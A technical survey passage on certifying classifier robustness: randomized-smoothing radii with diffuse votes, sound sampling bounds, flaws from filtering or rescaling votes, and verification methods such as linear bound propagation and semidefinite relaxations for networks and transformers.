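All the radii are sound. With two classes, the KL and Rényi certificates give about 80% of the exact radius and differential privacy gives a quarter. The order reverses as the votes spread, and for shares of 1% and 0.5%, the KL and Rényi certificates give only a third of the exact radius while differential privacy gives almost two thirds. In the last row, which would require about 200,000 classes, the KL radius is nearly 60 times smaller than the exact one.

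The KL and Rényi radii shrink so much because these certificates limit the change in the whole vote, and the two leading classes in the second row have only 1.5% of it. Dividing both classes' shares by 1,000 divides the KL threshold by 1,000 and the KL radius by about 32. The half-space argument limits each class separately. A region with a small share can grow only at a limited rate, so the exact radius falls only from 0.062 to 0.038. Differential privacy also compares the shares of individual classes, so its certificate does better here than the KL and Rényi certificates, although it is older and generally looser.

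### Choosing another divergence or another kind of noise

KL is one of the f-divergences. An f-divergence between two distributions P and Q is the average under Q of f(P/Q), where P/Q is the ratio of their densities and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The data processing inequality holds for every f-divergence, so each one gives a certificate by the same reasoning. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* uses this to handle many kinds of noise with one method. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees*, studies how the choice of divergence affects the certified radius.

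The f-divergence with f(u) = max(u − λ, 0) can match the exact formula. It equals the largest value of P(S) − λQ(S) over all regions S. For two Gaussians, a half-space attains this maximum, and using every λ from 1 upwards recovers the half-space bound for each class. Lecuyer and colleagues' certificate uses only λ = e^β and a looser estimate of the divergence. The loss for diffuse votes therefore comes from using KL or Rényi, not from divergences in general.

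Other noise can suit diffuse votes better still. For l1 distances, which add up the absolute changes to all coordinates, Li and colleagues use Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially. With a noise scale of b, they certify a radius of

−b × ln(1 − p_A + p_B)

This is 0.405b for shares of 2/3 and 1/3, but only 0.005b for 0.01 and 0.005. A simpler argument gives a much larger radius in the second case. Moving Laplace noise by an l1 distance r changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(r/b), so each class's share changes by at most that factor too. The top class stays ahead until r reaches

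(b/2) × ln(p_A/p_B)

At a ratio of 2:1, this radius is 0.347b, whether the two classes together have all the votes or one vote in a million. It is slightly smaller than the radius from Li and colleagues' formula when there are only two classes, but about 70 times larger when the two shares are 0.01 and 0.005. Both radii are sound, so we can use the larger one.

### When the system discards some votes

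All these formulas use shares of all the noisy copies. Some systems first discard copies, such as those on which the base classifier isn't confident, and calculate shares from the rest. Khilji and colleagues show that putting these shares into the Gaussian formula can give an unsound radius, because moving the input also changes how many copies are kept.

Their counterexample has a single number as input, two labels and σ = 1. The system keeps a noisy copy only if the base classifier's top softmax probability is above 90%. Copies below −1 pass this test and count as votes for label 0, and copies above 1 pass and count as votes for label 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. The formula then gives a radius of 0.191, but the system's label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away.

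Label 0 gets 18.4% of all the copies and label 1 gets 13.6%, while the system discards the other 68%. With these shares, the full formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The half-space argument still works because it compares two regions and doesn't require them to fill the space. The shortcut gives no certified radius because neither label has a majority of all the copies. Systems that discard votes therefore need the full formula even for a two-class task.

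Divergence certificates have an advantage in some of these systems. Khilji and colleagues prove that the KL and Rényi radii remain valid for shares of the surviving votes if the variance of the surviving copies never exceeds σ² in any direction, wherever the noise is centred. In one example, the system keeps only copies in two narrow bands, and the true distance to the boundary is 0.1. The KL certificate gives a radius of 0.095, while the full formula, which uses shares of all the copies, gives 0.041. The Gaussian formula with the surviving copies' shares gives 0.119, which is unsound because it exceeds the true distance. But the Gaussian formula is also sound with those shares if the region in which copies survive is convex.

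### Adding the gradient of the vote

The half-space formula gives the largest radius that the vote shares alone can certify, so a larger radius requires more information. Levine and colleagues add the gradient of the top class's share, which measures how fast the share changes as the input moves. A half-space has the steepest gradient possible for its share. If the measured gradient is smaller, the top class can't occupy a half-space, and the worst case becomes a slab with rival regions on both sides. With a gradient of zero, the two rival regions are equally large, so moving the input in either direction brings it closer to one and further from the other.

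Levine and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight when only the top share and the length of its gradient are known. The gain is largest when the gradient is zero, and the table lists this maximum gain for σ = 0.5.

| Top share | Radius from the share alone | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.127 | 0.340 |
| 80% | 0.421 | 0.634 |
| 99% | 1.163 | 1.288 |

The relative gain is largest for weak majorities and shrinks to 11% when the majority class has a 99% share. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because the gradient is rarely zero and estimating it takes many samples. With Levine and colleagues' estimator, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of input values. Even on handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, they saw no significant gains with fewer than 10 million samples per image.

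An alternative called dipole smoothing runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and on its mirror image, which has the same noise subtracted instead of added. If both copies get the wrong label, the errors lie in opposite directions, so no single move can bring the input closer to both. The number of samples this method needs doesn't depend explicitly on the size of the input. Dipole smoothing modestly increased the certified radii for many CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, especially with a million samples. The gains were mostly for images with small radii, and some large radii shrank, typically by less than 1%.

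Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues independently derived the same l2 certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. They calculated that estimating the whole gradient would take about 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image, so they estimated only its length and largest entry, using 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. The gain in l2 certified accuracy was marginal. The gains were larger for l1 changes and for l2 changes limited to an image's red channel, because the gradient shows that some directions are safer than others.

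Both groups certify that the top class keeps more than half the votes, so their experiments provide no evidence about diffuse votes, where no class has a majority. Levine and colleagues outline an extension that uses a separate gradient for each class and can certify a diffuse vote. With this extension, the runner-up isn't the only rival that matters, because a class with fewer votes may have a steeper gradient. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and the top class has 40% of the votes, the runner-up 10% and a third class 9%, while every other class has less. Suppose also that the gradient is zero for the top two classes and as steep as possible for the third.

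| Certificate | Radius |
|---|---|
| Full formula without gradients | 0.257 |
| Gradients, checking only the runner-up | 0.49 (unsound) |
| Gradients, checking the third class too | 0.40 |

The remaining classes can't overtake the top class sooner than the third can, so 0.40 is a sound radius. It is more than 50% larger than the radius without gradients. Computing this radius for a large vocabulary would require estimating the gradient for every token, or assuming that each unmeasured token has the steepest gradient its share allows.

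A proven Lipschitz constant for the base classifier can also help, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* combines one with smoothing. The constant limits how fast the classifier's scores can change, which rules out the worst-case half-space because it jumps from one label to another at its boundary.

### Limits in high dimensions

The Gaussian formula gives an l2 radius that doesn't depend on d, the number of input values, but converting that radius to l-infinity does. Changing every value by up to ε can produce an l2 change as large as ε√d, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. An l2 radius of 0.5 then protects against changes of about 0.0013 per value, or about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

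Changing the noise doesn't remove this problem. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) summarises a series of impossibility results. For lp distances with p above 2, which give more weight to the largest changes, the largest radius that certain families of noise can certify shrinks with the input dimension d in proportion to d^(1/p − 1/2), or 1/√d for l-infinity. Noise strong enough to certify a larger radius would make the classifier useless.

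Higher resolution can increase the guaranteed l2 radius. Cohen and colleagues consider a classifier that first averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so an image with twice the width and height can take twice the noise and still produce the same votes, which doubles its l2 radius. But √d doubles too, so the guaranteed l-infinity radius stays the same.

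Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the limits come from how little information the certificates use. A vote share measures how much of the noise falls in the top class's region, but not the region's shape. They study two-class problems with uniform noise inside a ball and a cone-shaped decision boundary. When the cone is very narrow, the task is almost trivial, and the true share after an attack approaches 100% as d grows. The certificate's lower bound on that share approaches zero, so the certificate fails.

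They also tested whether the standard certificate misses useful information about networks trained on CIFAR-10. If the certificate is as good as possible at an input, slightly enlarging the noise ball must lower the top class's share. When they increased the ball's radius by 0.05, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so a certificate that uses more information could do better there.

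Such information could come from higher derivatives or from additional noise distributions. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed share at one point determine its value everywhere, so the impossibility results don't apply to certificates that use these derivatives. Their certificate stops at a top share of 50%, but applying the same argument to every class would also locate the boundaries of a diffuse vote. Ettedgui and colleagues show that votes under enough noise distributions can approximate the exact answer as closely as desired. These extra votes are needed only for certification, so they don't reduce the smoothed classifier's accuracy. But in the general proof, the number of distributions grows exponentially with d, and reducing it requires prior knowledge of the decision boundary.

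## How can many class probabilities be estimated without breaking the guarantee?

The smoothing formulas use each label's vote share among all possible noisy copies, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Users instead draw a finite number of copies, count the votes, and replace each share with a bound that is very likely to hold. The top class gets a lower bound and its rivals get upper bounds, so as long as the bounds hold, sampling error can only shrink the radius.

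### From counts to bounds

The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Suppose a label gets k votes from n copies, and the user accepts an error probability of α. The lower bound is the share at which k or more votes would have a probability of exactly α. A lower true share would make k or more votes even less likely, so the bound exceeds the true share with a probability of at most α. For example, a label with 4,000 votes out of 10,000 has a lower bound of 38.5% at α = 0.001. Similarly, the upper bound is the share at which k or fewer votes would have a probability of α. The interval uses exact binomial probabilities, so it is valid for any number of copies, while a bell-curve approximation can fail when a share is close to 0 or 1.

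Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/n), which is 99.93% for 10,000 copies. This limits the radius to 3.20σ, and using 100,000 copies raises the limit only to 3.81σ.

The interval is valid only if we choose the label before counting the votes. Suppose that 1,000 labels each have a true share of 0.1% and that we draw 10,000 copies. A label needs 22 votes for its lower bound to exceed 0.1%, which happens to any particular label less than once in 1,000 runs. But in about half of all runs, at least one of the 1,000 labels gets that many votes, so if we pick the winner and compute its interval from the same votes, the interval fails that often instead of 0.1% of the time.

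The standard remedy is to choose the top class on a small first batch and compute its bound from a fresh second batch, as *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes for image fingerprinting. The first batch can be small because a wrongly chosen class will almost always fail the test on the second batch, and the procedure will then abstain.

### Dividing the error among the classes

The shortcut that merges all rivals into one class needs an interval only for the top class, so that interval can use the whole error allowance, α. The full formula also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's share, but the class that ranks second in the sample may not be the true runner-up. One solution is the Bonferroni correction, which bounds all c classes at once. If each interval has an error probability of α/c, the chance that any of them fails is at most α, even if the counts depend on one another.

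For a class with no votes among n copies, the upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the allowed error. With 10,000 copies and an error of 0.001, the bound is 0.00069. Splitting that error across all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary raises it to 0.00177, about 2.6 times as large. For c classes the bound is roughly ln(c/α)/n, so it grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. The larger bound matters most when the vote is nearly unanimous, and merging the rival classes works better in that case.

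*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* proposes class partitioning, a compromise between the two methods. It uses the first batch to sort the classes into groups: the top class, the runner-up, and a pool of all the others. While the pool has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves the pool's largest class into its own group. The second batch then provides one bound per group. A pool's share is at least as large as that of any class in it, so an upper bound on the pool's share also holds for each of those classes.

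In tests on 500 ImageNet images, class partitioning usually left three to five groups to share the allowed error, instead of 1,000 classes. The tests used 100 noisy copies of each image to form the groups and 10,000 to bound the groups' probabilities. Merging all rival classes into one group worked better when votes were concentrated, and computing a separate interval for each class worked better when heavy noise spread the votes out. Class partitioning stayed close to the better of these two methods and beat both in some intermediate cases.

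Pooling can also save computing time. For some Tiny-ImageNet images, one implementation of joint intervals spent more than 95% of its time computing the intervals, because many classes had almost no votes. Its developers merged all classes with fewer than five votes, which made the radii slightly smaller. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) merges all classes outside the top two to bound the gap between those two directly.

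A pool is less useful when the votes are scattered over thousands of tokens. Suppose 40% of the votes go to one token, 10% to another, and the rest to 5,000 tokens with 0.01% each. A first batch of 100 copies typically contains about 50 of these rare tokens, with one vote each. Class partitioning gives 40 of them their own groups, which leaves 10 votes in the pool, as many as the runner-up has. But those 40 tokens together have only 0.4% of the votes, so in the second batch the pool gets almost half the votes, more than the top token, and the method gives no radius.

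### Why half the error is enough

If the user has fixed the top class in advance, the error need not be divided among the rivals. The user can compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every rival, each with an error of α/2, half the total allowance, and then use the largest upper bound. One of the rivals is the true runner-up, though we don't know which. Its bound fails with a probability of at most α/2, and the largest bound is at least as high. The other rivals' bounds may fail without harm, because the radius depends only on the largest rival share.

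*Bridging the Theoretical Gap* warns against splitting the error in half, a method it attributes to earlier work by Voráček and Hein, and gives a counterexample. The warning is justified when all the intervals must hold at once, as they may have to when the same votes also determine the top class. In the version of separate bounds the paper describes, the top class is the one with the highest lower bound, so a class can win by chance, as in the example with 1,000 equal labels. Choosing the top class from a separate first batch of votes removes this problem.

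The next table compares the methods for 10,000 copies, an error of 0.001 and σ = 0.5. In the scattered vote, one token gets 4,000 votes, another gets 1,000, and 5,000 others get one each.

| Method | Radius for a unanimous vote | Radius for the scattered vote |
|---|---|---|
| Merge all rivals | 1.60 | none |
| Divide the error among 50,257 tokens | 1.46 | 0.216 |
| Class partitioning | 1.58 | none |
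| Half for the top token, half for the largest rival bound | 1.59 | 0.233 |

With exact shares, the scattered vote would have a radius of 0.257, so the last method loses less than a tenth of that radius. The vocabulary size doesn't appear in this method's error allowance.

Very diffuse votes still require many copies, because small shares are hard to measure and the highest count among many rivals tends to overstate that rival's true share. For example, a token with 1% of the votes against 990 rivals with 0.1% each has an exact radius of 0.191. With 10,000 copies, the top token gets about 100 votes and the highest-scoring rival gets about 21, so the certified radius is below 0.05. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius is about 0.14.

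### Counting only the copies that survive a filter

A larger sample doesn't help if the wrong kind of share is used in the formula. In the earlier counterexample from Khilji and colleagues, the system discards noisy copies between −1 and 1. Shares calculated from the remaining copies gave a radius of 0.191, although the label changes only 0.1 away. The table shows how the votes shift over that distance.

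| | Input at −0.1 | Input at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies kept with label 0 | 18.4% | 15.9% |
| Copies kept with label 1 | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| Copies discarded | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| Label 0's share of the kept copies | 57.6% | 50.0% |

The half-space argument limits how fast a region's share of all the copies can fall. If a region has 57.6% of them, the input must move at least 0.191 before that share falls to 50%. But the surviving copies come from the two tails of the noise, where a small move causes a large relative change in the number of votes. Moving the input by 0.1 cuts label 0's votes by 14% and raises label 1's by 17%, so the lead among the surviving copies disappears almost twice as fast as the formula allows.

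No correction that uses only the survivors' shares and σ can fix this. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any top share between 50% and 100%, some filter puts the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input. They do this by moving the two surviving tails outward. If the system in the example kept only copies below −3 or above 3, an input at about −0.335 would get 90% of its surviving votes for label 0. The Gaussian formula would give a radius of 1.28, nearly four times the distance to the boundary.

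Using each label's share of all the copies fixes this, and it gave the correct radius of 0.1 in the original example. The system can still discard copies before it votes, because dividing both labels' counts by the number of remaining copies never changes which is larger.

For a finite sample, Khilji and colleagues choose the top label from a first batch of noisy copies, then count all the labels and the discarded copies in a second batch. They compute two upper bounds on the strongest rival's probability and use the smaller. One comes from the rivals' separate counts, and the other from the combined count of the top label and the discarded copies, since no rival's probability can exceed what remains. This takes no more runs of the model than counting survivors, but the number of noisy copies must be fixed in advance, because drawing copies until a set number survive requires different statistics.

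### What filtering does to real image certificates

Khilji and colleagues found the faulty calculation in the published image code of AuditVotes, a defence designed mainly for networks that process graphs. The code keeps a noisy copy of an image only if the model's top softmax probability exceeds 90%, then uses the number of copies kept as the sample size. They ran the code on every CIFAR-10 test image, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies per image, and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,021 similar photographs. The table gives the share of images that each method labels correctly and assigns a radius above 0.5.

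| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of surviving copies (unsound) | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Shares of all copies, same filter | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| Ordinary smoothing without a filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

Invalid radii occur in practice. Khilji and colleagues searched for label changes around 128 CIFAR-10.1 images, selected without looking at the model's outputs. For 12 of them, they found a perturbation smaller than the claimed radius that changed the filtered system's answer, and confirmed the change with 250,000 fresh copies each of the original and perturbed images. In one case, the label changed at a distance of 0.164, although the claimed radius was at least 0.185. The search could have missed other cases, so 12 is a minimum.

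The KL and Rényi certificates can safely use survivors' shares only if the survivors' variance stays within σ² in every direction, wherever the noise is centred. Measuring the variance at one input can't establish this, so Khilji and colleagues built a filter that provably meets the condition. They projected each noisy copy of the image onto a fixed direction, added a constant, and kept the copy if the absolute value of the result was between 0.0625 and 0.25. With σ = 0.25, the surviving values lie in an interval of length 2σ, and no distribution on such an interval has a variance above σ². The filter leaves the noise in all other directions unchanged.

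A test of this filter used the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, with 100,000 noisy copies per image to estimate the shares. At a radius of 0.2, the Rényi certificate correctly certified 892 images, and the certificate based on the shares of all copies correctly certified 725. At a radius of 0.5, the counts were 381 and zero. The Rényi certificate can therefore recover much of what the general repair loses.

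Ordinary smoothing certified still more images, 948 at radius 0.2 and 529 at 0.5. In a separate test of nine confidence thresholds for the AuditVotes model, the best setting was no filter. These results cover only one trained network and one noise level, but they give no reason to filter votes to get larger certificates.

### Rescaling the top two classes

Rescaling the top two vote shares to sum to 100% causes the same error, even without an explicit filter. Suppose the top token has 1% of the votes and the runner-up has 0.1%. With σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.191. Dividing both shares by their 1.1% total gives 90.9% and 9.1%, and the two-class formula then gives a radius of 0.668. Similarly, shares of 40% and 10% become 80% and 20%, which raises the radius from 0.257 to 0.421.

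Rescaling amounts to discarding every copy that votes for another token, and the number discarded changes as the input moves, as it does with a confidence filter. The larger radius is invalid because the full formula is tight. For shares of 1% and 0.1%, there is a base classifier whose smoothed label changes just beyond 0.191, well inside the claimed 0.668.

A system can safely rescale each noisy copy's softmax probabilities over two tokens before averaging them across the copies. The half-space bound applies because the rescaled value is a fixed function of the noisy copy and lies between 0 and 1. But the certificate covers a system that chooses only between those two tokens, so a third token could still overtake both in the original model.

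### Fewer copies with the same guarantee

Sampling is slow. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 100,000 copies of each would take more than 1,500 hours on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used.

Stopping once the votes are clear enough saves time. An ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't allow this, because each extra check adds another chance of error. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the chosen probability, so the user can stop at any point. Voráček developed such a method for smoothing in 2024. In a comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), Voráček's method cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of standard sampling at every reported radius for networks trained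 on noisy images.

### One run instead of 10,000

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling at the time of use with a second network, called a surrogate. The method first runs the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and records the share of votes for each class. The surrogate learns to predict those shares from the unaltered image, so certifying a new image takes one run of the surrogate.

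The surrogate's predictions can be too high, so Park and colleagues subtract a safety margin δ. To set it, they sample real votes for each image in a separate calibration set and calculate how far the surrogate's top probability exceeds the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. They choose δ large enough to cover a fixed fraction of these differences. If the surrogate predicts 90% for a new image and δ is 5 percentage points, the certified share is 85%, which gives a radius of 1.04σ. The method uses the two-class shortcut, so it gives no radius if the certified share is at most one half.

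The guarantee is an average over inputs. For a new image drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images, the corrected share is valid with at least the chosen probability, which was 75% in the main experiments. With ordinary sampling, the permitted error applies to each input separately, and a fresh sample gives an independent chance of a correct bound. The surrogate, however, always gives the same answer for the same image, so if its prediction is too high by more than δ, that image's certified share is always wrong.

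The 75% also doesn't apply separately to images that receive a positive radius. An image with no radius can't have an invalid one, so the errors may be concentrated among the images that do have one. The average also holds only if new inputs resemble the calibration set, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses inputs on which the surrogate is overconfident.

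On average, the surrogate's results were close to those of sampling, which Park and colleagues also ran with a permitted error of 25%. The table gives the share of test images with a correct label and a positive radius.

| Dataset | Classes | σ | 10,000 copies | One surrogate run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 0.25 | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.25 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.10 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
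| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.10 | 27.98% | 27.43% |

For borderline images (those with a certified share between 50% and 75%), both methods gave an average radius of 0.08 on the first two datasets and 0.03 on the others. Creating the training data takes a lot of computation, so the surrogate saves computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 uses. Compared with methods that already stop sampling early, it needed about 200,000 uses on CIFAR-10 to do so.

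### Sampling from an approximation

Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing approximates the distribution of class probabilities under noise instead of sampling real noisy votes. It treats the network's earlier layers as linear near the input, so Gaussian noise in the input becomes approximately Gaussian noise in the logits. It then replaces the resulting distribution of softmax probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. Drawing 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution takes little compute. Lin and colleagues count how often the predicted class has the highest probability in these samples, apply a Clopper–Pearson bound to that count, and put the result into the two-class formula.

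This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, it reduces the time per image from 123.5 seconds to 10.8. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it reduced the time for one compact network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

However, the Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real network's votes under real noise. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on one part of that difference, the error from replacing Gaussian logits with a Dirichlet distribution. The limit contains a constant they don't calculate, applies only when the logits vary little, and isn't included in the certificate. It also leaves out the error from treating the network as linear.

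Their own results suggest that the difference is large. The following figures are for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5.

| Method | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 real noisy copies | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

At this noise level, a radius of 1.0 requires the top class to have at least 97.7% of the votes. Under real sampling, essentially no correctly classified images reached that share, but the approximation assigned a share that large to about three quarters of the test set. With a sample of 100,000 for each share, sampling error is too small to explain the difference.

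The higher figures don't prove that adversarial examples exist within the reported radii, since a network can be more robust than its vote shares show. But the proof behind the radius assumes a vote share that these networks don't have. The proof can't be applied to the Dirichlet vote instead, because the half-space argument requires the classifier to stay fixed while only the noise shifts, and the linear approximation changes with the input. The reported radii are therefore estimates, and a user who needs a certificate still has to sample the network itself.

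## How can a network be verified against every rival class at once?

Verification certifies the original network, without random noise or sampling. A verifier takes a region of inputs, such as every image whose pixel values each differ from those of a given image by at most 0.01, and computes a lower bound on the margin over each rival class that holds throughout the region. If all the lower bounds are positive, no input in the region gets a different label.

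### Following a region through the network

The simplest verifiers pass intervals from layer to layer, but these intervals can be wider than necessary. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and another computes y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. Interval propagation then puts y₁ + y₂ between −4 and 4. But the sum equals 2x₁, because x₂ cancels, so it lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation gives the wider range because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, although no input makes both equal to 2.

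Linear bound propagation avoids this error by bounding each neuron from above and below with linear functions of the previous layer, then substituting backwards until only the inputs remain. In the example, it finds the exact range.

A ReLU neuron needs an approximation if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. When the input y lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(y) never exceeds y/2 + 1, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Suppose the margin is 3.5 − ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂). The sum of the two ReLU outputs is then at most (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

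| Method | Upper bound on the sum of the ReLU outputs | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds | 3 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds after splitting the region | 2 | 1.5 |

Linear bounds prove the label stays the same, but interval bounds don't. The last row uses branch and bound, which splits the region according to whether each uncertain neuron's input is positive or negative. Every ReLU is linear within each part, so the result is exact. Given enough time, this method can settle any verification question about a ReLU network, but n uncertain neurons can produce 2ⁿ parts.

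The error from intervals can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear bounds with intervals in three networks that classify handwritten digits. The final bounds barely changed in the shallowest network, but changed by up to 5.6 in a deeper one and by up to 792 in the deepest.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

A verifier checks one region size at a time, and binary search uses the results to find a radius. If the verifier succeeds at 0.2 and fails at 0.4, the next check is at 0.3, and each check halves the gap. The certified radius is the largest size at which a check succeeded. A failed check may only mean that the bounds were too loose, so it doesn't put an upper limit on the robust radius unless the verifier also finds an adversarial example.

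A model with K classes has K − 1 margins to check, and each may reach its minimum at a different input. Bounding each logit once and comparing the results would take less computation, but terms shared by two logits would no longer cancel. Suppose the predicted class's logit is 2x₁ + 3 and a rival's is 2x₁, with x₁ between −1 and 1. The margin is always 3. Bounded separately, the first logit is at least 1 and the second is at most 2, so the lower bound on the margin is −1, which is too low to certify the prediction.

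Linear methods can process many margins in one batch and reuse the bounds for earlier layers, but this takes memory. α-CROWN adjusts the slope of the lower line for each uncertain ReLU neuron to get the best final bound, and it stores separate slopes for each output property. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments, the weights of a digit classifier took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights between two graphics cards saved no memory.

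### One optimisation problem for all rivals

Semidefinite relaxations account for products of neuron values as well as the values themselves, which can give tighter bounds than linear methods but takes much more computation. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) sets up a separate problem for each wrong class, so an ImageNet classifier would need 999 per image. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines these problems into one.

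They start with an exact description of the network. Its variables are the outputs of all the neurons, plus a switch β_j for each rival class j. For a ReLU neuron with input a and output z, the constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, and z × (z − a) = 0

The last constraint forces z to be either 0 or a, and the first two leave only the correct choice. If L and U are known limits on z, the constraint (U − z) × (z − L) ≥ 0 keeps it between them. Exactly one switch equals 1 and the others equal 0. The problem is then to minimise

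logit of y − sum over all j ≠ y of β_j × logit of j

The minimum is reached at the most dangerous rival class, so it equals the smallest of the K − 1 separate minima. The model is quadratic because it multiplies variables together. It is unrelated to the second-order Taylor bounds used in curvature certificates, and it describes ReLU networks exactly even though they have no finite curvature bound.

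Solving the exact problem is impractical even for small networks. Boyer and colleagues therefore replace each product of two variables with a new variable and arrange the new variables in matrices. They require these matrices to have no negative eigenvalues, which is always true of matrices of actual products, but they no longer require each entry to equal the product it replaced. The relaxed problem is convex. Every solution of the exact problem is still allowed, so the relaxed minimum can't exceed the true one, and a positive relaxed minimum proves robustness.

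The relaxation also allows fractional switches, which blend several rivals and can loosen the bound. Boyer and colleagues add constraints to limit this, including one that requires the selected rival's logit to be at least as high as every other rival's.

Pruning makes the problem smaller. If a rival's highest possible logit is no higher than another rival's lowest, the first is never more dangerous than the second, so its switch can be removed. Neurons that output zero throughout the region can be removed too. A neuron whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged, so a linear formula can replace its variable. But this substitution creates products of variables from distant layers, and the matrices cover only neighbouring layers. Boyer and colleagues put linear bounds on these products, which makes the relaxation somewhat looser.

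They compared the combined method with two that solve a separate problem for each rival class. For each method, the table lists how many correctly classified images it certified and its average time per image.

| Network | Rivals | Combined problem | Separate problems, some optional constraints | Separate problems, no optional constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 100 neurons | 9 | 25 of 96, 98 minutes | 41 of 96, 62 minutes | 41 of 96, 9 minutes |
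| MNIST, 9 × 200 neurons | 9 | 71 of 100, 84 minutes | 56 of 100, 203 minutes | 56 of 100, 15 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 121 of 139, 35 minutes | 26 hours for one image | 20 hours for one image |

The combined problem is much faster to solve with 99 rivals, but it isn't always tighter. It certified fewer images on the smaller MNIST network. On the larger one it certified more, but it also used 60% of the optional constraints, against 10% for the separate problems in the fourth column, so combining the rivals may not explain the whole gain. The CIFAR-100 test can't show whether combining them is tighter, because the separate methods ran on only one image. The CIFAR-100 network also classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and the certified l-infinity radius was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step.

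In another test, Boyer and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 67 classes. The time to solve the combined problem stayed roughly constant as the number of classes grew, while the time to solve the separate problems rose steeply. A language model's vocabulary would still be difficult to handle, because each switch adds a row and a column to the last matrix. With 100,000 tokens, that matrix would have more than 10 billion entries unless pruning removed most of the rivals.

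### Why transformers are harder to verify

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Attention in a transformer multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, turns the resulting scores into attention weights with softmax, and multiplies those weights by other input-dependent quantities.

Softmax is hard to bound because the same exponential appears in its numerator and denominator. If two scores, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1, the first attention weight, e^a/(e^a + e^b), lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately with intervals gives an upper limit of 3.69, although an attention weight can't exceed 1.

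An earlier verifier, CROWN-BaF, used linear bounds but also broke softmax into exponentials, a reciprocal and a product, which lost part of this connection. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds softmax as a single function. Each attention weight rises with its own score and falls as the others rise, so its extremes lie at known corners of the region. GaLileo can then calculate the slope of the bound for one score at a time. With n scores, this takes 2n cases, while a direct extension of earlier methods could need 3ⁿ.

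Products cause a similar difficulty. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then x + y − 1 and −x − y − 1 are both valid lower bounds on xy. The first is exact at (1, 1) but too low by 4 at (−1, −1), and the second is the reverse. Any weighted average of the two is also valid, and all have the same mean error over the square. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use gradient descent to find the weighted average that gives the best bound on the margin under test. They also tried planes that touch a curved bound on xy. They call that curved bound quadratic, a third meaning of the word.

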